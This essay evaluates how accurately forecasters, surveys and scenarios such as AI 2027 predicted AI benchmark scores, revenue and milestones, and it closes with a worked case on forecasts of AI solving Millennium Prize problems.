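OpenAI's internal figures, published in *Research acceleration* (2026), suggest a similar gap. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the company's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours. By METR's formula, a model with a 40-hour horizon and the same β as GPT-5 should finish about 89 percent of three-hour tasks.

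Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the strongest case that the trend misleads people. He used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real research tasks that their models could finish 80 percent of the time. Faisal reports Naam's results as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Naam estimates that METR's chart would lead one to expect horizons 33 and 41 times as long, and says the gap is growing. He didn't have METR measurements for these models, so he estimated their horizons from Epoch AI's index. But even the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR measured for Claude Mythos is about 12 times OpenAI's figure and 20 times Google's.

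One objection is that some real tasks may be impossible, for instance because the instructions leave out something essential. If 15 percent of tasks are impossible, a model has to finish 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. With GPT-5's β, that makes the model's 80 percent horizon about five times shorter, though the model is no less capable. Impossible tasks could therefore explain some of Naam's gap, but it would take more of them to explain all of it. They wouldn't explain why the gap is growing unless they were also becoming more common. His evidence of growth covers only a few months, a very short period by the standards he applies to others.

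Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of employees.

The economic evidence is mixed. Todd notes that AI hasn't yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters expected. In a survey that Epoch AI analyzed, the median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but they were earning $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold in a year, and it grew nearly fivefold. The same forecasters expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did. They were roughly right about most of the test scores.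 Epoch AI suggests that they did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate, and recommends collecting more.

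## How forecasts of unprecedented AI progress turned out

If unprecedented events can't be forecast, then forecasts of things that no AI system had done before should have missed by a lot, and in no consistent direction. We can test this because several organizations have collected and scored such forecasts since 2022. Large errors alone wouldn't be enough to prove it, because a forecaster who knows that she usually guesses too low can guess higher next time, which she couldn't do if her errors went in random directions.

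### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Participants could choose from 172 questions. Some would have answers within two years, and others not until 2100. They made their forecasts before ChatGPT, which came out a month after the tournament closed.

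The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know whether people who disagreed about existential risk could persuade each other. In four stages, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers. The institute offered prizes for reasons that improved other people's forecasts. For dates after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's answers. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, hardly anyone changed their mind.

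The median superforecaster gave a 1 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median expert gave 6 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent and AI experts at 3 percent. Extinction included a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The figures for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period were 2.13 and 12 percent.

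There are several reasons not to rely on these numbers. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about existential risk is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts who signed up dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusual. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk. This supports the superforecasters less than it might seem to, because their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with each other.

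The wording of the question can also affect estimates. In a separate survey of the public, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees thought the tournament's participants would be less easily swayed. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still change an estimate tenfold.

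Some of the answers were also inconsistent. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar) reports that superforecasters surveyed after the tournament gave a 3.8 percent chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as the world economy growing by more than 15 percent in any year. When asked directly about such growth by 2100, they gave a 3 percent chance. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because it covers the same event over 30 more years.

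### The first 38 answers

Nobody can check the extinction estimates yet, but 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers by mid-2025. Four of these were about what AI systems would achieve. Three concerned scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

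| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress on all four, and the superforecasters were further off each time. How strongly this favors the experts depends on how independent the four outcomes were. If they were fully independent, we could multiply the probabilities, which gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, and so favors the experts' view of AI by a factor of about 65. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If they amounted to a single outcome, the factor would be 24.6 divided by 9.7, or about 2.5. I think the lower figure is closer, because anyone who had foreseen the improvement in language models would probably have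 done well on all four.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much. So the participants weren't too cautious about technology in general. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

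Across all questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have placed them at about the third percentile of the tournament. But individual participants didn't beat the rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend, which anyone could apply without knowing the subject.

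The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works well on such questions, but it would have worked badly on the AI questions, because it implies that test scores would stay at their 2022 levels. The success of the trend rule counts against the view that the future can't be forecast, because extending a trend is a way of forecasting. It also counts against the idea that experts can improve much on a trend by thinking hard about it.

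Combining forecasts helped more than expertise. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend.

### Five tests, one year ahead

AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, ran a survey with a shorter horizon. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would be by the end of that year. Epoch AI describes the respondents as mostly early in their careers, and many worked or studied in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Such a group might be prone to overestimating how fast AI would improve.

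| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

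The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Those for Cybench and OSWorld were too low, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. On every test, the median forecast was much closer to the result than the starting score was, so here the forecasters beat the no-change rule.

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24 percent, up from the previous best of 2 percent. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that this score already exceeded the median earlier respondent's forecast for the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that forecasts made before the announcement were about 30 points too low and later ones about 10 points too high. The overall median fell between the two groups and happened to match the result.

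Epoch AI's explanation of the Cybench miss identifies two avoidable mistakes. Some respondents cited the test's difficulty but didn't look at how quickly scores had been rising. Others thought that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would invite scrutiny. The second mistake was about companies' behavior, so knowing more about AI would not have prevented it.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. Averaged over the five tests, 81 percent of the ranges did. This near-perfect match is evidence against the idea that people have no basis for probabilities about such things, but the evidence is limited because the 684 ranges concerned only five outcomes. If Cybench scores had risen a little further, many of the ranges would have missed at once.

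The same people did worse on matters outside the tests. They underestimated the revenue of three leading AI companies by almost half and overestimated public concern about technology. Only 58 percent of their ranges for revenue contained the true figure. Epoch AI checked whether the survey's starting figure explained the revenue error. The survey had put the companies' combined revenue at $4.7 billion a year, based partly on data from August 2024, but by the end of that year it was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would at most triple, and tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion, far short of the actual $30.4 billion.

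Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability to act autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score works out at 0.26, about what you would get by answering 50 percent every time, though three outcomes are far too few to judge forecasting skill. Many respondents argued correctly that models would struggle to invent new weapons threats. But the weapons rating could also rise if models gave non-experts meaningful help in creating a threat, and respondents wrongly expected that models would not.

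### Professors, economists and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has more senior members, including computer science professors, economists and staff at AI companies, but its forecasts of test scores were less accurate. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32 percent at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, and most other panelists predicted lower scores. The best score reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

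Respondents to AI Digest's survey gave a median forecast of 40 percent for the end of 2025. They answered more than six months before Todd did, and still came much closer than a panel with far better credentials. They may have followed AI test scores more closely, or their enthusiasm may have happened to match what came next, but one forecasting test isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

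Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, reached the panel's forecasts even sooner. In a survey that ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33 percent, about five years earlier than the median forecast. Todd, who had forecast 23 percent for the end of 2026, puts the best score at 53 percent by the end of 2025.

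A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to those that some AI system could already solve. The experts were still wrong about the question they answered, but a jump from one problem to five is weak evidence of how much AI had improved in general.

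Revenue is harder to dismiss, since it doesn't depend on a handful of problems. Superforecasters on the panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. Todd reports that the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most panelists also expected people to be using AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Forecasters were even further off on famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

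### The "AI 2027" scenario

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which a fictional company automates its programming, then its AI research, and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. Many readers thought this absurdly fast. The story included enough numbers for its writers to compare it with later events.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with real events by estimating a pace for each prediction. A pace of 100 percent means events are keeping up with the scenario. At 75 percent, something that takes a year in the scenario takes 16 months in reality. They found an overall pace of about 65 percent for 2025. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four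 months late. Progress on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was much slower than predicted. In the scenario, the best score rises from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, while the actual best was 74.5 percent.

The overall pace depends noticeably on how one weights the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so counting every prediction equally raises the average pace to 75 percent and the median to 84. Lifland and Kokotajlo had a sensible reason for averaging within categories first, since they thought computing power mattered less than what AI systems could do.

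In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate to about 75 percent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of roughly 70 to 90 percent. The August comparison leaves out the test scores predicted for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, so the increase may come partly from comparing a different set of predictions.

Some events also aren't following the story's path, although describing the result as a pace assumes that they differ from it only in speed. China hasn't merged its leading AI projects as it does in the story, and the survey of public concern that the writers chose as a measure had barely moved, which they call their biggest error. Revenue has run well ahead of the story, in which the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion.

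Progress at three-quarters of the scenario's predicted speed does not by itself show that its writers were too optimistic about AI. The scenario described what they thought was the single most likely course of events, and they considered delays more probable than faster progress. Lifland's median date for AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030, well after the scenario's. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413 in AI Digest's survey, and that two colleagues who also agreed to share their names came 10th and 16th.

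Other people have checked the scenario's predictions. In April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) rated 27 of 53 as confirmed, ahead or on track and 4 as behind, with the rest still emerging or too early to test. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for a 2024 essay of the same name that predicted AGI by 2027, rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The investor-run State of AI Report counts 33 full successes among the 69 predictions it has graded since 2018. These counts are hard to interpret because they give bold and easy predictions equal weight, and nobody attached the probabilities needed to score the predictions properly.

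### What company leaders said

Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, though only slightly. His rule of thumb is that when they said something would happen in six months, it took six to 18 months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher on prominent predictions. Its anonymous compilers had settled five predictions by August 2026 and judged four of them wrong. Three came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, Elon Musk of xAI predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce.

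The two verdicts are compatible because the Ledger counts a prediction as wrong if the event happens a year late, while Todd counts it as nearly right. For a business deciding what to build next quarter, a year's delay may be all that matters. A government preparing for AI that can do most programming would be much better off with a forecast that is a year too early than one that is ten years too late.

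Altman's prediction also fails Tetlock's clairvoyance test, because people who agree on the facts can disagree about whether it came true. By September 2025 Anthropic was earning more than $500 million a year from its coding agent, so customers were paying for a lot of its work. But Lifland and Kokotajlo note that agents for everyday errands, such as ordering food, struggled to find users.

### Which way the errors ran

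Since 2022, forecasts of what AI systems would be able to do have mostly been too low. This is true of all four AI questions in the tournament and of the panel's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. An earlier analysis for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes also underestimated test scores, but overestimated most other signs of progress, including computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

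Older forecasts don't show this pattern. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing high-school essays. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the predictions six years later and concluded that the researchers had got the overall pace about right. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu reviewed predictions by well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and found them generally wrong. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu reviewed the predictions of Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, who had called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue grew by 22 percent in each of 2024 and 2025 and by 30 percent in the first half of 2026.

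The recent pattern is probably weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, we tend to find out that a forecast was too low sooner than we find out that one was too high. If someone predicts that AI will score 32 percent by the end of 2026 and it scores 40 percent in 2025, we know at once that the forecast was too low, but we can't call any forecast too high until its deadline passes. Todd scored forecasts in October 2026, and many had deadlines at the end of that year or later. The one forecast he thinks may turn out too high, his median of $225 billion for the leading companies' annual revenue, was still open. The Olympiad question had a similar bias, because it was about the year in which an AI system would win gold and could only be resolved once one had.

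AI Digest's survey avoids this problem because all its questions had the same deadline. Its errors were smaller and less one-sided. The forecasts were clearly too low for two test scores, too high for one and nearly exact for two. But its respondents were unusually optimistic about AI progress, so they may just have had less of the bias that affected other groups.

The second reason is the choice of questions. Researchers usually build tests from tasks somewhat beyond current systems, and AI companies then work hard to improve their scores. Forecasters ask about the most closely watched tests. A random sample of things that AI couldn't do in 2022 would have included folding laundry and running a hospital ward, and forecasts about those tasks might have looked more accurate, or even too optimistic. The prediction that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete, for example, is the fourth failure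 on the Ledger's list.

Even after allowing for both, I think the forecasts of test scores from the tournament and the panel were too low because most people expected progress to be slower than the recent trend. A forecaster can correct this kind of error. Todd says he had corrected his own by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

The panel as a whole was slower to learn. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI. Two months later the panel's experts made forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro that were again far too low, and in spring 2026 they underestimated how quickly AI would manage longer tasks. But panelists have raised their estimates of AI's eventual importance. The institute asked them twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity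 is an 8. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

It is hard to know how large a correction to make. Todd expected AI to take more than five years to score 97 percent on FrontierMath, but it came within three points of that in 13 months, so he would have needed to speed up his forecast on that question about fivefold. *AI 2027* would have needed to slow its forecast by about a quarter. The survey respondents who had just seen o3's results overshot on FrontierMath, as people do when they correct for a surprise by assuming the next one will be just as big.

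The record therefore counts against the view that nobody can say anything useful about unprecedented AI progress. Forecasters beat the no-change rule on test scores a year ahead, and their larger errors went in a consistent direction and had a likely cause. The record doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who accepted that people can forecast milestones. Nearly all of these questions were about new levels of something researchers were already measuring. Forecasts of how companies, governments and the public would respond had less data behind them, and their errors went in both directions.

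### From milestones to extinction

If people who are good at predicting AI milestones agreed about the risk of extinction, their agreement would be some evidence about that risk. The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions with their estimates of various long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, so the most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried than the others.

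With so few answers, many of them unrelated to AI, a modest correlation could easily have gone unnoticed. A more basic obstacle is that the Forecasting Research Institute found surprisingly little disagreement on 45 shorter-term questions between the participants most worried about AI and those least worried. An outcome is a reason to trust one person over another only to the extent that the first gave it a higher probability.

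AI Digest's survey ran into the same difficulty on a nearer question. Respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 forecast AI test scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This is a good reason not to conclude from the respondents' overall accuracy on the tests that their median date of 2030 is on track, which the AI Futures Project remarks would be the naive reading. Epoch AI suggests that some people expect a later date because they doubt that test scores measure progress towards replacing workers, and high scores don't prove them wrong.

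The next large batch of tournament questions will have answers in 2030, and some should show more clearly which group forecasts better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1 percent chance and the median AI expert 9 percent, though only five AI experts answered. If Bostrom says so, the result will favor the experts' forecasts of when AGI arrives over the superforecasters' by a factor of nine.

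Evidence that AI is progressing faster than superforecasters expected would leave most of the argument about extinction unsettled. In the survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median was 1 percent, compared with their 0.225 percent for extinction from AI without that assumption. The AI experts' median rose from 2 to 6 percent. So even if superforecasters became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median would still be half of what the experts' was without that assumption. Most of the disagreement is about what happens once AGI exists, which no test score or revenue figure has measured.

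## A worked case: would AI solve a Millennium Prize Problem?

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven famous mathematics problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. That year the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the remaining six by 2027, 2030 and 2040. AI solved two of them in the autumn of 2026. One of the forecasters had already explained his reasoning in detail, so we can see which parts of it helped.

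### What would count as solved

The forecaster was Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works with FRI on the panel. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says he began with the wording of the question. AI would count as having substantially assisted if five specialists agreed that its part of the solution was original, important and probably impossible to produce without AI. A problem would count as solved only when the Clay institute declared it solved.

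The Clay Mathematics Institute will consider a solution only if a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. A solution therefore had to be published by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027, and by the end of 2028 to count by the end of 2030. Mayland thought there was almost no chance of publication by the end of 2025, so he would have given 2 percent for 2027 no matter how good he expected AI to become.

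The only award so far took much longer than two years. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the institute didn't announce the award until 2010, according to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*.

### Base rates from 4 to 20 percent

Mayland's interviewer suggested a base rate of one solution every 25 years, because mathematicians had solved one problem since 2000. Mayland replied that the problems are much older than the prize. The Navier-Stokes equations date from 1822, and he put the average age of the seven problems at about 100 years.

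He didn't turn this into a probability, but it's easy to do. Seven problems open for 100 years each make 700 problem-years, with one solution. At that rate, the chance of solving one of the six remaining problems within five years is 6 × 5/700, or about 4 percent. A trader on Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved* counted 500 problem-years instead, which gives 6 percent.

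Both counts are flawed because they include years before 2000, which were bound to contain no successes. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) says the institute chose questions that "have resisted solution over the years", so no problem solved before 2000 could be on the list. Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, might well have been included if Andrew Wiles hadn't proved it in the 1990s, after more than 350 years. Counting only from 2000 leaves about 153 problem-years (25 for each of the six open problems and three for Poincaré) and raises the five-year rate to 20 percent.

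| Start of the count | Problem-years per solution | Chance in five years | Chance in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| When each problem arose (from Mayland's average) | 700 | 4% | 3% |
| When each problem arose (Manifold trader) | 500 | 6% | 4% |
| 2000 | 153 | 20% | 12% |

The last column is closer to what FRI asked, because the two-year wait left only about three years for someone to publish. But starting in 2000 ignores a century of failure that shows how hard these problems are. All of the figures also describe human mathematicians. AI's only record on such problems was a few years of not solving them, which is too little for the rule of succession to be much help.

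### How Mayland reached 40 percent

Mayland considered using AI's scores on mathematics tests as another reference class. He thought the hardest questions in FrontierMath were closer to the Millennium problems than those in the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the Millennium problems require deep thought over very long periods, and he told the interviewer he didn't know whether the tests were a useful class.

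Mayland also tried to correct for his bias toward seeing these problems as extremely hard. They might be easier for a machine, since according to *Moravec's paradox*, AI can be good at things people find hard and bad at things they find trivial.

A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced Mayland's forecast the most. Early in 2025, Hassabis said the company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem. Later press coverage suggested he meant Navier-Stokes. Mayland couldn't check the claim, so he had to decide whether Hassabis was exaggerating. He thinks such judgments are important in forecasting because nobody can be an expert on everything.

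Finally, he carried out a *pre-mortem*, in which he imagined that his forecast had failed and worked out why. If it was too low, he had probably overestimated how hard the problems were for AI, and if it was too high, he had believed too much hype, and larger models and new designs had disappointed. He thought it was more likely to be too low. A forecaster who believes that should usually raise the number, unless he expects the less likely error to be larger.

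Mayland settled on a probability of 40 percent by 2030 and 80 percent by 2040. The panel's medians for 2030 were about half his, at 20.4 percent for experts and 20.5 percent for superforecasters. He had expected the panelists to give more weight to Hassabis's remark, and guessed that some had never seen it or that the two-year rule had lowered their forecasts.

The panel's medians happen to match the base rate of one solution every 25 years. But that rate doesn't account for the two-year wait, and it includes solutions in which AI played no part. Adjusting for both would give a probability below 12 percent, so the typical panelist was probably expecting AI to speed up progress.

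### Other forecasts

Todd reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Traders were more optimistic in another play-money market, Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* In July 2025 they gave a 55 percent chance that AI would solve one between 2025 and 2029. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which only 17 people answered, was stricter. It required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result.

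| Forecasters | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | AI solves a problem of this kind | median around 2054 |
| Manifold traders, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem | 55% in 2025–2029 |
| FRI panel, 2025 | AI solves or substantially assists, and the Clay institute accepts it | about 20% by 2030 |
| Mayland, 2025 | same as the panel | 40% by 2030 |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | AI works alone, and a journal publishes the proof | median December 2035, with 26.5% before 2030 |

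The forecasts differ partly because they answer different questions. A person could, without contradiction, give a 55 percent chance that AI solves a problem by 2029 and a 20 percent chance that the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts an AI solution by 2030.

Todd says few people foresaw how fast AI would progress in mathematics. One was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who predicted it in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

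### Navier-Stokes

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The prize problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must keep moving smoothly, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, concludes that it can. In the proof, a smooth force pushes on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks.

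OpenAI had been training a new model since August 28. On September 1 its researchers heard rumors that someone had solved two Millennium problems, so they set the model to work on all six. One group grew to around 10,000 copies working at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first copies started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

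"We didn't expect it to solve any," said OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The rumors were false and came from work by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. A false rumor therefore helped determine when OpenAI found its proof, and no forecaster could have worked out the date from base rates or test scores.

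Buckmaster complained that OpenAI had started only after hearing about their project, and that he got no answer when he asked whether it had trained its model on drafts they had put into its software. OpenAI says its researchers and agents never saw the work before its release, but that it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. For forecasters, the dispute matters most to a question like Metaculus's, which requires AI to work independently. OpenAI's staff had also chosen which versions of the problem to try and passed useful ideas between groups of agents.

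### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of a particular function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. These zeros control how the prime numbers are spread out. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* stated that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

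In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner in California on November 19 where someone asked him how long it would be until AI proved the hypothesis, and suggested several more years. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore. AI had recently proved that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function are at most 3/8 away from the critical line, while mathematicians had previously known only that the distance is less than 1/2. He woke the next morning to the news that Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the full hypothesis.

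Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) followed a day later. By then, volunteers had confirmed that the code proved the right statement and had run the proof through several independently written checking programs. They declared full confidence in the proof.

Forecasters had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to take much longer. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that the central estimate on Metaculus days before the announcement was 2035, and that a month before that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the Metaculus date had been in the 2040s as recently as July. He thinks the comparison is slightly unfair, because many people on Metaculus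 rarely update their forecasts, but he doubts that fresh forecasts would have been anywhere near 2026.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports a better forecast. After the Navier-Stokes result, FRI's superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that someone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. That was far above the base rate, since less than four months remained and even the rate since 2000 implied only about a 1 percent chance over that period. The proof doesn't show that 10 percent was unreasonable.

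### Solved, but not yet officially

AI has solved the problems, but FRI's question is still open. In late November the Clay institute listed both as "active" and had awarded no prize for either. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports the institute's position that a computer check isn't enough and mathematicians also have to understand the proof.

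That will take time. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own check of the code, which passed, and began writing a guide for human readers. The 265-page draft still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A team at Anthropic has cut the code to about 76,000 lines. When the institute wrote its rules, mathematicians usually became confident in a proof by understanding it. Lean made them confident in this one within a day, but understanding it may take years.

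If a journal published one of the solutions in mid-2027, the institute couldn't consider it until mid-2029, 18 months before the 2030 deadline. Recognition would come in 2034 if it took seven years, as it did for Perelman.

The delay could reverse the ranking of the forecasts. If the institute accepts an AI solution by the end of 2030, Mayland's 40 percent will earn the best Brier score (lower is better) at 0.36, against 0.63 for the panel's median and 0.92 for the 4 percent base rate. If the institute takes longer, the same forecasts will score 0.16, 0.04 and 0.002, and the base rate will do best even though it gave AI the lowest chance of solving a problem.

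The same distinction applies to Todd's forecast of 7 percent by the end of 2027, which he calls "woefully off". It was far too low as a forecast of AI's abilities. But if he was answering the panel's question, which had the same deadline, it was too high, because the two-year rule makes official acceptance by then impossible. Anyone who took Mayland's 2 percent for 2027 as a forecast of what AI could do would also have badly misread it.

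The wording about AI's contribution could also cause trouble. Months before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, more than 900 pages long and written without AI. Masullo says it still has problems. If he can fix them, the five specialists might reasonably doubt that a proof was impossible without AI. The Navier-Stokes solution could still settle the question.

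### Which inputs helped

Hassabis's remark helped Mayland most. A year and a half from early 2025 is mid-2026, only a couple of months before OpenAI's announcement, although Hassabis was talking about his own company. Even a forecaster who distrusted AI companies could have used the remark by applying Todd's rule of thumb that events take one to three times as long as company leaders say. That gives a range from mid-2026 to mid-2029, most of which falls before the end of 2028, the last date for publishing a solution that could count by 2030.

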